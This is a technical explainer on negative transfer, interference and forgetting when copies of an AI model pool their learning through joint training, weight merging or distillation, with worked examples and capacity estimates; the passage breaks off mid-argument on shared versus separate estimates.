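# Negative transfer and interference when many AI copies pool what they learn from different tasks

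## What pooling lessons means and how to tell when it fails

An AI model is stored as a long list of numbers, its weights, so a developer can run thousands of copies and give each a different task. One copy might repair software while another answers legal questions. If the copies also train on their work, their weights diverge, and the developer may then want a single model with everything they learned. Pooling means combining what several copies learned, or what one model learned on several tasks, into one set of weights. The pooled model is sometimes as good as the copies it came from, or better, but sometimes it is worse at a task than a copy that trained on that task alone.

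Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, makes the best-known case for pooling in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* He argues that thousands of copies of one model can each study a different dataset and share what they learn by averaging the changes in their weights. He says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person. People can't share knowledge this way because no two brains have the same wiring. A pupil has to imitate what the teacher says and does, which is slow.

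In an interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton estimated that a sentence contains about 100 bits and that two people exchange perhaps 10 bits a second. Two copies of a model with a trillion weights can average all of them, which Hinton estimates lets them share trillions of bits a second. A person speaking at 10 bits a second would need about 3,000 years to convey one trillion bits. In that interview, Hinton said the copies were billions of times better than people at sharing information. The figure is millions of times in the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, which he gave in June 2025, but either is large enough for the argument.

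Both figures, however, measure how much information the copies can exchange, which doesn't guarantee that the information is useful or that a lesson survives the averaging. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* reproduces a fuller description from the Big Technology Podcast, in which each copy works out how its own data would change its weights, and then every copy adopts the average of the proposed changes. Hinton calls this "very democratic". Suppose one copy's data push a certain weight up by 0.4 and another's push it down by 0.4. The average change is zero, so neither lesson changes that weight.

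A weaker version of the claim doesn't require averaging. The developer records what the copies did and how it turned out, then adds those records to the training data for the next model. Lessons arrive weeks or months late, but no one has to combine weights while the copies are running. This is closer to how developers operate. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports that a frontier model's weights stay frozen once it is deployed. Anything a working copy retains is therefore stored outside the weights. Pathways AI, in an essay on the economics of agent swarms, describes large collections of text files that software inserts into an agent's context (the text the model has in view) when they seem relevant.

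However, training a model on records of its own work does not by itself teach it anything new. Suppose a developer samples many texts from a model and trains the same model to predict them. The average prediction error is −Σ p(x) log q(x), where p(x) is the probability the original model gives to text x and q(x) is the probability the model in training gives to it. This error is smallest when q equals p, which is already true when training starts, so on average the model does not change. The records must include information the model did not already have, such as the result of a software test, a measurement, or a customer's complaint, or else the developer must sort good attempts from bad. If the sorting lets mistakes through, the next model learns them. The weaker version therefore replaces the problem of combining weights with the problem of choosing data, and it still ends with one model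 training on all the tasks.

### Weights, gradients and further training

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, which sets how strongly one unit's activity affects the next, and training adjusts these weights. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton explained the procedure to the writer Yascha Mounk using a network that decides whether a picture shows a bird. Given a picture of a bird, the network puts the chance of a bird at 55 per cent. Backpropagation sends the error back through the network and computes, for every weight at once, whether a slight increase or decrease would improve the answer. The gradient collects these directions, and a gradient step moves every weight a little in the helpful direction, so that the answer becomes, say, 55.001 per cent. The new weights are θ − ηg, where θ is the old weights, g is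 the gradient of the error and η is a small step size.

As Hinton told Mounk, a change that helps with one picture of a bird can make the answer worse for other birds, so training has to average over a few hundred examples at a time.

If the copies average their changes after every step, Hinton's scheme is equivalent to training one model on all their data mixed together. Suppose N copies start from the same weights θ, and copy number i computes a gradient gᵢ on its own data. If every copy adopts the average change, the new weights are θ − η(g₁ + … + g_N)/N, where η is the learning rate. A single model taking one such step on an equal mixture of all N datasets would reach the same weights, because the gradient of an average error is the average of the gradients. This equivalence no longer holds in general once each copy takes many steps by itself, because from the second step on, the copies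 compute their gradients at different weights. In the interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton describes copies that synchronise while they read. The equivalence does not cover a thousand copies that work apart for a month and only then combine their weights.

Such copies all start from the same model, called the base model, and a copy trained further on only one task or domain is a specialist. There are two main kinds of further training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers, and each gradient step raises the probability of the words in the example. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Training is on-policy when it uses outputs the model produces during training, as reinforcement learning usually does.

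A specialist's task vector is its weights minus the base model's weights, written τ = θ_specialist − θ_base. If a toy model has two weights, 0.50 and −0.20, and training changes them to 0.53 and −0.21, the task vector is (0.03, −0.01). A large model's task vector has billions of entries or more.

An adapter is a small set of new weights that a developer adds to a model and trains while leaving the main weights unchanged. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), expresses the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 LoRA adapter for it needs 2 × 8 × 4,096, or 65,536, which is about 0.4 per cent as many. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook and adds that it would take an unwieldy number of notes to turn a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

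### Four ways to pool

Joint training is training one model on data from all tasks mixed together. Each step averages over the tasks in proportion to their share of the mixture, so someone has to set the shares. The developer also needs all the data at the start, which is awkward when the copies keep working, because a model that finished joint training in February lacks anything new a copy learns in March.

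Sequential training takes the tasks one after another and needs only the current task's data, so it suits lessons that arrive over time. But while the model trains on legal questions, no term in the training loss measures whether it can still write code, so the updates can overwrite the weights that coding depended on. Transformer describes the usual precaution, which is to mix some of the old data in with the new. With enough old data in the mix, sequential training becomes joint training.

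Weight merging combines the weights of finished specialists by arithmetic, without further training. The general formula is θ_base + λ(τ₁ + … + τ_N), where τᵢ is specialist i's weights minus the base weights and λ is a scaling number. Setting λ to 1/N gives the plain average. Merging takes little compute and doesn't require the specialists' data, which may be private or gone. But unlike joint training, which measures error on every task as it runs, merging doesn't measure whether the resulting weights work, so the merged model has to be tested afterwards.

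Distillation trains a student model to match the output probabilities of a teacher model. In an example from *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teacher that classifies a picture as a dog also gives a small probability to "wolf" and a smaller one to "turtle". From these the student can learn that dogs resemble wolves more than turtles, which the label alone would not show. Raising the temperature setting flattens the probabilities, making the small ones larger and easier to learn from. To pool lessons by distillation, a developer can train one student on the coding specialist's probabilities for coding prompts and the legal specialist's for legal prompts.

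Distillation is an old method. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, compressed an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, into a single model and significantly improved the acoustic model of a heavily used commercial system. But the models in an ensemble usually all train on the same data, so they learn roughly the same things and the student has one task to learn. A student distilled from specialists in different tasks has more to learn, because each specialist has learned something the others haven't. Distillation is also a form of the imitation that Hinton finds so slow between people. A teacher network conveys more than a human teacher because it gives a probability for every possible next word, while a person gives only the word, but the student must still train on a great many examples.

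### Interference, negative transfer and forgetting

Interference occurs when an update made for one task worsens performance on another. Suppose one client's documents use British spelling and another's use American. An update that makes "color" more likely for the second client may make "colour" less likely for the first, until the model learns to tell the two clients apart. Interference can therefore be temporary, and a lot of it may occur during training without lasting harm to the model.

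Negative transfer is the outcome in which a model does worse on a task than it would have if it had learned that task alone. Identifying it requires a comparison with a training run without the other tasks, which the developer may never have done. Most disputes about pooling begin with this comparison.

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of an earlier ability after training on something new. Transformer reports that researchers first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago and that large language models still have the problem. Detecting it means comparing one model's earlier and later scores. If a model scores 70 on coding, then trains on law and drops to 45, it has forgotten. If a jointly trained model reaches 65 on coding where training on coding alone would have reached 70, that is negative transfer rather than forgetting, because the model never scored 70.

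### The choice of baseline

This example uses three tasks and invented scores, given as the percentage of test questions answered correctly. Each ordinary specialist trains for one unit of computing on its own task. The pooled model trains for three units, one on each task. A second kind of specialist also trains for three units, all on a single task.

| Task | Base model | Specialist (1 unit) | Specialist with equal compute (3 units) | Pooled model (3 units) |
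|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 60 | 66 | 56 |
| Legal questions | 50 | 60 | 65 | 63 |
| Translation | 70 | 75 | 76 | 68 |

Pooling succeeds on coding and legal questions but fails on translation when the pooled model is compared with the base model. It succeeds only on legal questions when compared with the ordinary specialists, and on none of the three tasks when compared with specialists with equal compute. The pooled model's scores are the same in all three comparisons, so a report that pooling "works" means little unless the reader knows which baseline the experimenter used.

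The ordinary specialist is the fairest comparison for judging whether lessons survive pooling, because it trained on the task as much as the pooled model did but had no other tasks to learn. By that standard, coding and translation show negative transfer, while legal questions benefited from training alongside the other two. The equal-compute specialist matters to someone who needs only one task and has a fixed budget. It is a severe standard for a collective, because three such specialists use nine units of compute and the pooled model uses three. The base model is the easiest to beat, but it is needed for checking abilities that no specialist trained. If the pooled model has become worse at arithmetic, for example, there is no arithmetic specialist to compare it with, so only the base model's score can reveal the loss.

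Retained gain puts the comparison into one number per task. It is the pooled model's improvement over the base model divided by the specialist's improvement:

retained gain = (pooled − base) / (specialist − base)

With the ordinary specialists from the table, coding gives (56 − 40)/(60 − 40) = 0.8, so the pooled model kept four fifths of the specialist's gain. Legal questions give 13/10 = 1.3, and a value above 1 means the pooled model beat the specialist, presumably because something in the other tasks' data helped. Translation gives −2/5 = −0.4, and a value below 0 means the pooled model is worse than the starting model. With the equal-compute specialists in the denominator, coding gives 0.62 and legal questions give 0.87, so the pooled model no longer beats the specialist on legal questions.

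The ratio is unreliable when the specialist learned little. On a test of 500 questions, chance moves a score near 70 by about two points (one standard error), so the translation result could easily be zero or slightly positive. If the translation specialist had improved by one point instead of five, the same two-point drop would have given a ratio of −2. If the specialist did not improve, the ratio is undefined.

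Averages over tasks need the same care. The mean of the three retained gains is 0.57. Dividing the pooled model's total improvement (27 points) by the specialists' total improvement (35 points) gives 0.77, which is higher because the large gains in coding count for more. Both figures are respectable, but a reader who saw only one of them would not know that translation had fallen below the base model.

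## Theory: how updates from different tasks collide

When copies pool what they learned, each copy's update also changes the model's performance on tasks the copy never worked on. For small updates, a short calculation gives the size and direction of the change.

### The inner-product rule

Let L_A be the loss on task A, meaning the error that training reduces, and let g_A be its gradient. If the weights move by a small amount δ (a list with one entry per weight), L_A changes by approximately g_A · δ. The dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A training step for task B moves the weights by −ηg_B, with η again the step size, so

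change in L_A ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

If the inner product is positive, the step for B also lowers A's loss. If it is negative, the step raises A's loss, which is called gradient conflict. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) used these two signs to define transfer and interference between training examples in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*. Because g_A · g_B equals g_B · g_A, if a small step for B harms A, a small step for A harms B. Riemer and colleagues point out that help and harm both come from sharing weights. Two tasks that share no weights have an inner product of zero, so a developer who separates them to prevent interference also prevents them from helping each other.

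Dividing the inner product by the lengths of both gradients gives the gradient cosine, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (the same direction). In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) tracked this cosine while training Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning on a mixture of mathematics and general chat. The mathematics and chat gradients frequently conflicted.

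### Two tasks and two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, both starting at 0, and each task's loss is half the squared distance from the weights to that task's optimum. Task A's optimum is (2, 1) and task B's is (−1, 1). The starting losses are ½(2² + 1²) = 2.5 for A and ½(1² + 1²) = 1 for B. Training on either task raises the second weight, but training on A raises the first weight while training on B lowers it.

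At the start the gradients are (−2, −1) for A and (1, −1) for B. Their inner product is −2 + 1 = −1 and their cosine is −0.32, so the tasks conflict mildly. A step for B with η = 0.1 moves the weights to (−0.1, 0.1). The rule predicts that A's loss will rise by 0.1, and the actual rise is 0.11.

Training to completion gives these results:

| Method | Final weights | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
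| No training | (0, 0) | 2.5 | 1 |
| Specialist in A | (2, 1) | 0 | 4.5 |
| Specialist in B | (−1, 1) | 4.5 | 0 |
| Joint training, equal shares | (0.5, 1) | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| Averaging the specialists' changes | (0.5, 1) | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| Adding the specialists' changes | (1, 2) | 1 | 2.5 |
| Training on A, then B | (−1, 1) | 4.5 | 0 |
| Training on B, then A | (2, 1) | 0 | 4.5 |

Joint training more than halves A's loss but leaves B's loss higher than it was before any training. An early check would have missed this. As the weights move in a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), B's loss first falls to 0.9 because the second weight is improving, then climbs to 1.125 as the growing error in the first weight adds more loss than the second weight's improvement removes.

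The result depends on each task's share of the training data. If A supplies a third of the data instead of half, joint training ends at (0, 1), with losses of 2 and 0.5, and both tasks improve on the starting model. Both improve whenever A's share is between about 26 and 47 per cent, but no share brings both losses to zero.

Averaging the two specialists' changes gives the same weights as joint training, but only because both losses curve equally in every direction. Distillation from the two specialists would also give those weights if the student's error on each task were the distance between its weights and that specialist's. Adding the changes overshoots because each specialist moved the second weight by 1, so the sum moves it by 2. Sequential training completely overwrites the first task's value for the first weight, and A ends with a loss of 4.5, up from 2.5 before any training.

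### Why the cosine can mislead

The inner-product rule treats each gradient as constant, but gradients change as the weights move. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, write the full change in A's loss as

change in L_A = g_A · δ + ½ δᵀH̄δ

where H̄ is the curvature of A's loss, averaged along the path. In the two-weight example the curvature is 1 in every direction, so the second term is half the squared distance the weights travel. That accounts for the extra 0.01 in the step for B. It also accounts for all the forgetting under sequential training. Once training on A has finished, g_A is zero and the inner-product rule predicts no harm from any step. But the weights then travel a distance of 3 to reach B's optimum, and ½ × 3² = 4.5.

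Ding and colleagues saw something similar in a language model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking by reinforcement learning on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The mathematics score fell from 66.49 after the mathematics stage to 59.90 after question answering and 57.66 after creative writing. Yet the cosine between the gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed close to zero.

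The contrast is weaker than it looks, because they measured that cosine in a separate run of joint training. Mathematics finished that run at 64.80, only two points below the specialist's 66.84, which is roughly what we would expect from a cosine near zero. The nine-point fall happened in sequential training, where mathematics had already converged and curvature should matter most. The direct evidence for curvature is mixed. At the end of the mathematics stage, the loss curved 4.5 times as sharply along the changes they had identified as harmful as along random changes in the same layers. By the end of the question-answering stage, the curvature along those harmful changes had become negative. Each result also comes from a single training run.

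The cosine also doesn't measure the size of the gradients. If B's loss in the two-weight example is multiplied by 10, as might happen with a grader that awards points on a larger scale, the starting cosine is still −0.32. But joint training now ends with the first weight at −0.73 and A's loss at 3.7, which is worse than before training.

Language models show imbalances of this order. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on several tasks, sampling each equally often. The squared length of the gradient for code was up to 15 times that for competition mathematics. In a second mixture, the squared length for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that for harder mathematics. The arithmetic gradient was therefore up to 5.7 times as long, as if arithmetic had a learning rate 5.7 times as high.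 Yet code had some of the smallest gains in reward, and arithmetic improved least in the second half of training, so a larger gradient did not reliably mean there was more to learn.

The choice of objective can create an imbalance between prompts within a single task. Suppose a developer trains a model so that at least one of k attempts at a prompt succeeds. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the objective is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its gradient is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times the gradient of p. For k = 10, a prompt the model solves one time in ten gets a weight of 3.9, and a prompt it solves half the time gets 0.02. If updates that help the hard prompts harm the easier ones, this weighting can lower the success rate of a single attempt, as *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows.

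Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argued in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* that conflict between gradients is most damaging when it coincides with a large difference in their sizes and high curvature. The larger gradient dominates the average step, and curvature makes the result of that step worse than the gradients predict. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, a step along one task's own gradient gives that task only a quarter of the predicted improvement, and curvature also adds to the harm done to the other task. This combination occurs in practice. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) reports that when a developer simply sums two training objectives for an image model, the gradients are badly mismatched in size in 51.7 per cent of steps and the curvature is around a million.

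Yu and colleagues also stress that conflict alone need not slow training, since the average gradient still points towards a lower average loss. But conflict can still reflect a real trade-off between tasks, as in the two-weight example, where (0.5, 1) already gives the lowest possible average loss. Their method, gradient surgery, removes the conflicting part of each gradient. This may help a stalled optimiser, but it can't produce weights that suit both tasks if none exist.

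Gradients can agree overall, with a positive cosine, and still partly cancel. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) compares the gradients that different wordings of a prompt produce in Llama 3.2-1B. Their average cosine was 0.54, yet roughly a fifth of the gradient cancelled because the wordings pushed some individual weights in opposite directions.

### Dilution by averaging

Now let each task depend on its own weight. A's loss is ½(θ₁ − 2)² and B's is ½(θ₂ − 1)², so with both weights starting at 0, the losses are 2 and 0.5. A's specialist changes the weights by (2, 0) and B's by (0, 1). Adding the changes gives (2, 1), which solves both tasks. Averaging them gives (1, 0.5), which moves each weight only halfway to its optimum, even though the tasks do not conflict.

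Joint training avoids this problem. Averaging the two gradients halves each step, but the error remains, so later steps continue until both tasks are solved. The halving is permanent only when a developer averages specialists that have already been trained and doesn't train the result further.

If N specialists' changes are orthogonal and equally long, averaging them keeps 1/N of each change, which is a tenth with ten specialists and a thousandth with a thousand. Any scheme in which the specialists' shares add up to one shrinks the changes to some degree, including the merging formula in *USA* (2026), a paper on combining language agents from different domains.

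When the updates of three agents are averaged, a change that only one agent made shrinks to a third of its size. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this signal dilution in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*. They took three agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. Training had changed 3.2 per cent of the weights in the coding agent, 46.2 per cent in the tool-use agent and 54.3 per cent in the long-memory agent. In the tool-use and long-memory agents, over 40 per cent of the changed weights were ones that neither of the other agents had changed. When Yuan and colleagues added only an agent's unshared changes to the base model, that agent's skill improved and the other skills hardly suffered. When they scaled those changes down to a third, the skill dropped sharply.

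Adding the changes in full avoids dilution but makes the total step longer. N orthogonal changes of length 1 add up to a step of length √N, or about 32 for a thousand specialists. That far from the starting weights, the gradients computed there may be a poor guide to how the loss changes.

Suppose 101 tasks each need a change of length 1 in their own direction, so that each starts with a loss of 0.5. Suppose also that each task's loss has a slight curvature of 0.01 in every other task's direction. Adding all the changes removes a task's original loss, but the other hundred changes add 0.005 each, which brings the loss back to 0.5. This wipes out everything the specialist gained, even though no two tasks conflict at the start. Averaging the changes keeps only about 2 per cent of the gain. Adding them and multiplying the total by one half keeps 50 per cent, the most that any single scale can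 keep here. This is why task arithmetic, the basic form of weight merging, has a scale that developers tune.

Two updates can be nearly orthogonal even when they change many of the same weights. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) trained two specialists from Qwen3-8B on easier and harder tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. The task vectors overlapped on 65 per cent of the weights they changed, but their cosine similarity was 0.06 to 0.10. On the shared weights, the two changes had the same sign no more often than chance, so their contributions to the inner product nearly cancelled. McClendon cautions that a low cosine over the whole model can hide a strong overlap in the few directions that matter most.

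Specialists that change different weights can still interfere. Ding and colleagues listed the tenth of neurons in each layer that each specialist had changed most, and any two specialists' lists shared less than 19 per cent of their neurons. But when they listed the neurons most active while the model worked, mathematics and question answering shared 51.5 per cent. A change to one part of a network can therefore alter signals that another task depends on later in the network.

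### Contradictory lessons and crowded lessons

The first weight in the original example had to be 2 for task A and −1 for task B. That conflict disappears if the input identifies the task. Suppose the model outputs w + vc, where w and v are weights and the cue c is 1 on task A and −1 on task B. The correct outputs are 2 and −1. With w alone, the best compromise is 0.5 for both tasks. Adding the cue, with w = 0.5 and v = 1.5, gives exactly 2 and −1.

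Sequential training now works as well. Starting from zero, training on A moves both weights to 1, so the output on A is 2. Training on B then moves them to (0.5, 1.5), and the output on A is still 2. The reason is that the model's inputs, counting the constant that multiplies w, are (1, 1) for A and (1, −1) for B. A step on B changes the output on A by

−η × (error on B) × (inner product of the two inputs)

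and here the inner product is 1 − 1 = 0. Both tasks use both weights, but neither disturbs the other.

The cue has to be strong enough to prevent interference. If c is only 0.1 for A and −0.1 for B, the inner product of the two inputs is 0.99. Joint training can still find a perfect solution, w = 0.5 and v = 15, but training on A and then on B moves the output on A from 2 to about −0.9. A model may therefore be able to fit both tasks and still forget one of them, depending on how it is trained.

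The same reasoning applies to each layer of a large network. A layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W. If training adds ΔW to W, and ΔW times x is zero for every input from the old task, the layer's output on that task stays the same, as *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) explains. A layer that takes in 4,096 numbers has 4,096 orthogonal input directions, so if the old task's inputs occupy 500 of them, the other 3,596 are free for new updates.

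*Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) derives a formula with the same structure for a whole network. How a training step on one input changes the prediction on another depends on how far the prediction on the trained input was from its target and on how similar the network's gradients are for the two inputs. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, extended the formula to fine-tuning language models. The formula describes one small step, and the gradient similarities can change during training. For language models, however, *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the pattern of similarities stays remarkably stable during fine-tuning, which mostly amplifies features the model already has. If so, it should be much easier to pool updates from two tasks into a base model that already represents the difference between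 them clearly than into one that has to learn it during fine-tuning.

Task similarity alone is a poor predictor of harm. *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (Doan, Bennani and colleagues, 2020) showed that forgetting grows with the overlap between tasks in networks that behave almost linearly during training, but also depends on how much of the new task is left to learn. If the model already gets the new task right, training on it doesn't change the model, so it forgets nothing.

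*Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2024) measures how far two tasks rely on the same input features and how far they apply the same rule to those features. In a simplified theory of very wide networks, the error on the first task after learning the second is twice the difference between the two measures. Forgetting is worst when the tasks apply different rules to the same features, and mild when the features differ or when both features and rules match. Experiments on image tasks fitted the formula closely, and overlap between the raw inputs, including parts the tasks didn't use, had no effect.

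Shan and colleagues also considered networks with a separate output layer for each task. An infinitely wide network of this kind can learn a new task by training only the new output layer, without changing its inner layers, so it forgets nothing, however much the tasks conflict. A language model normally has one output layer for all tasks, so the cue for which task to perform has to come from the prompt.

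According to *The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023), a model can learn every task without forgetting only if a single setting of the weights is optimal for all of them. No such setting existed in the two-weight example where each task had one optimum. When each task had its own weight, any point on the line θ₁ = 2 solved A and any point on the line θ₂ = 1 solved B, so (2, 1) solved both. A large network usually has an enormous number of settings that solve a given task, which makes a shared solution more likely. When a shared solution exists, the proportions of the training mixture don't affect which settings are best, because any mixture that includes every task has its lowest loss at the shared solution.

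Lessons are crowded when a shared solution exists, or would exist in a larger model, but the updates interfere with each other. More weights, clearer cues or a better training method can help. *Distal Interference* (2024) shows that a model avoids interference between distant inputs if their gradients are orthogonal, but leaves open how large a model must be to achieve this.

Lessons are contradictory when they have different correct answers for the same input. Suppose one copy works for a shop that accepts returns for 30 days and another for a shop that accepts them for 14, and both train on the question "How long do I have to return this?" without the shop's name. Because the inputs are identical, any update that makes "14" more likely for one shop makes it equally likely for the other. If the examples are evenly split, the model minimizes its loss by giving each answer a probability of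 one half, and it will be wrong about half the time for both shops. Adding weights does not change this. The developer has to put the shop's name in the prompt or decide which answer to keep.

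## Theory: how much one model can hold, and when pooled data misleads

Lessons that don't contradict each other still need room in a model's weights. Researchers measure that room in bits. If a person attended one of 300 universities, all equally likely, storing which one takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits.

### Facts per weight

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small language models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave details such as a birth date, a university and an employer, which came to about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. The details were random, so a model had to store them. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the stored bits from how well each model predicted the names and details, ignoring the wording around them. When training presented every fact 1,000 times, the fullest models held just over 2 bits per weight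 and none held more than 2.3, across sizes from 1 million to 500 million weights. With 100 presentations, the fullest held about 1 bit per weight.

The models could also use most of what they had stored. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half. This ability depended on the biographies being worded in varied ways. When every biography of a person used the same sentences, the models stored almost as many bits, but earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li had found that such models could answer almost no questions about the people. If a copy records a lesson in only one form, the pooled model may therefore be unable to use the lesson even though it can recite the text.

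Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead of facts. Each string had 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million weights on more and more strings until the amount memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per weight. They describe this as a lower bound, because training may not find the best possible weights. Storing each weight with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

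These figures depend on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the random-data method with another family of small models and finds only about 0.8 bits per weight. Estimates of what a model of a given size could hold differ even more. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that 7 billion weights are enough to hold the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in the Wikidata database would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

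Both main storage studies also started from random weights, whereas a working copy starts from a base model that has already trained on a large amount of text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. Larger models have more room per token. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts GPT-4 at about a trillion weights and ten trillion training tokens, and calculates a capacity of 3 bits per token, but it counts about 30 bits for every weight. At 2 to 3.6 usable bits per weight, the result is 0.2 to 0.36 bits per token. Neither storage study measured how many new facts a finished base model can learn before it starts to lose old ones.

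The figures also don't apply directly to skills. A rule for multiplying numbers covers any number of examples and may need few bits. A shortage of capacity can even lead a model to learn rules. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorised individual examples until their capacity was full, and only then began to rely on patterns that also held for new text.

### Rare facts crowd out common ones

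A model can fail to learn a fact long before it is full. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed biographies of one group of people with biographies from a pool of 100 million others. Seven eighths of the training text came from the pool, whose members each appeared less than once on average. The models learned almost nothing about the people in the pool, but their capacity for facts about the first group fell by a factor of 20, even though those facts still appeared 100 times each. When the first group's facts appeared 300 times, capacity fell by a factor of 3, and at 1,000 times it fell by a factor of 1.3.

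Pooled records could easily look like this mixture. If a thousand copies each contribute many details that no other copy will need, those details may slow the learning of lessons that all the copies need. Repetitive text is much less harmful. When the other seven eighths of the text described only 1,000 people over and over, the models learned the useful facts as well as before.

Labelling the useful biographies with a special marker reduced the loss at 100 presentations from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The models learned, without being told, that text carrying the marker was worth storing. A developer could get a similar benefit by labelling each record with its source, which would also give the model the kind of cue that lets it keep conflicting tasks apart.

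### Rewards carry few bits

Reinforcement learning puts much less information into a model's weights than learning facts does. Thinking Machines' 2025 article *LoRA Without Regret* explains why. In supervised fine-tuning, a longer example answer can teach the model more. In reinforcement learning, a pass or fail carries at most one bit, even if the attempt contained thousands of tokens. It carries less when the result is predictable, falling to 0.47 bits if the model succeeds one time in ten and 0.08 bits if it succeeds one time in a hundred.

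The limit follows from counting the possible sets of scores. If the starting weights, prompts and random numbers used in training are fixed, only the scores can change the trained model. A run with k pass-or-fail scores can therefore produce at most 2ᵏ different models.

Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible, has about 3 million weights for this model. Training only this adapter worked as well as training all 8 billion weights. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million attempts, and Thinking Machines predicts that a small adapter could reproduce its results. In supervised fine-tuning on larger datasets, however, small adapters fell behind after a number of steps that depended on their rank. They kept learning,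 but more slowly. A pooled model that learns slowly may therefore be short of capacity even though its loss is still falling.

The one-bit limit applies only to information from the score. If a copy looks up a shop's returns policy, repeats it in an answer and gets a reward, training makes the model more likely to produce text containing the policy. This probably teaches the model to copy from documents it is given more than it teaches the policy, but some of the policy could get into the weights. Graders that give detailed marks also supply more than one bit. Even a few bits can make a large difference, because the base model may already have the skill and need only to learn when to use it.

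### A million copies and a trillion weights

A model with a trillion weights can store 2 trillion bits at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate. Suppose a million copies of it work on different tasks, with workloads invented for illustration. In one case, each copy reads 1,000 new records a day, each containing 50 bits that no other copy has found. In the other, each copy makes 100 attempts a day and learns one bit from each score.

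| Kind of lesson | New bits per day, all copies | Time to fill the model | Time to fill a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 50 billion | 40 days | 4 days |
| Rewards | 100 million | 55 years | 5.5 years |

The last column matters because the base model already uses much of the capacity. The times also depend on the storage rate. The facts would fill the whole model in 16 days at 0.8 bits per weight, and in 72 days at 3.6 bits. Overlap between the facts that copies find would lengthen the times more than a higher storage rate would. If 100 copies found each fact, filling the model would take 11 years.

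Training time may run out before storage does. The copies produce a billion records a day. If each record is 50 tokens long and must be repeated 1,000 times in training, one day's records require 50 trillion training tokens, more than three times what the 8-billion-weight model needed for its entire training. Larger models may need fewer repetitions, since *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites evidence that 7-billion-weight models acquire facts much more effectively than 1-billion-weight ones. But even 100 repetitions would require 5 trillion tokens a day. A collective gathering facts at this rate would do better to keep most of them in searchable files.

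What a model learns from rewards takes up so little of its capacity that when pooling these lessons fails, gradient conflict is a more likely cause than lack of capacity. An experimenter can check this by repeating the run with a larger model.

### When a shared average beats separate estimates

Pooled data can give the wrong answer for a particular task even when the model has unlimited capacity. Suppose each of N copies works for a different shop and estimates the average time that shop's customers take to return goods. The true averages have variance τ² across shops. Individual customers' return times have variance σ² within a shop, and each copy sees n customers.

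If a copy uses only its own customers, the expected squared error of its estimate is σ²/n. If every copy uses the average over all customers of all shops, the expected squared error for a typical shop is

σ²/(Nn) + τ²(1 − 1/N)

The first term is the noise that remains after averaging Nn customers. The second is the difference between one shop and the average shop. Subtracting their sum from σ²/n leaves (1 − 1/N)(σ²/n − τ²), so the pooled estimate is better only when τ² is below σ²/n, regardless of the number of shops.

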